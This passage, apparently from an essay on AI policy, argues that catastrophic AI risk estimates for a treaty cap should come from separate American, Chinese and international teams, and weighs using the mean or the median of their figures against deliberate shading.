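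It would be much harder for one government to control the estimate if several independent bodies produced it. The three centres that tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 published slightly different figures without controversy. The existing AI bodies would not give the same assurance, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and they draw on much of the same literature. A better arrangement would have, say, an American, a Chinese and an international team work separately from the same definitions, because agreement between them would be hard to dismiss.

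The three national teams would probably disagree, however, and each government would then cite its own. Suppose they put the risk at 0.4%, 0.9% and 3%. The mean, 1.4%, would exceed a 1% cap, but the median, 0.9%, would not. The mean is the better default for individual experts, who mostly say what they believe. National teams might shade their answers deliberately, and the median limits how much that can change the result. If the lowest team cut its figure from 0.4% to zero, the median would not move, and no single team could push it outside the range between the other two figures. But the median also limits the effect of a high figure from an honest team that has found something alarming. A treaty could use the median for enforcement and let any team that puts the risk far above the cap demand an urgent review.
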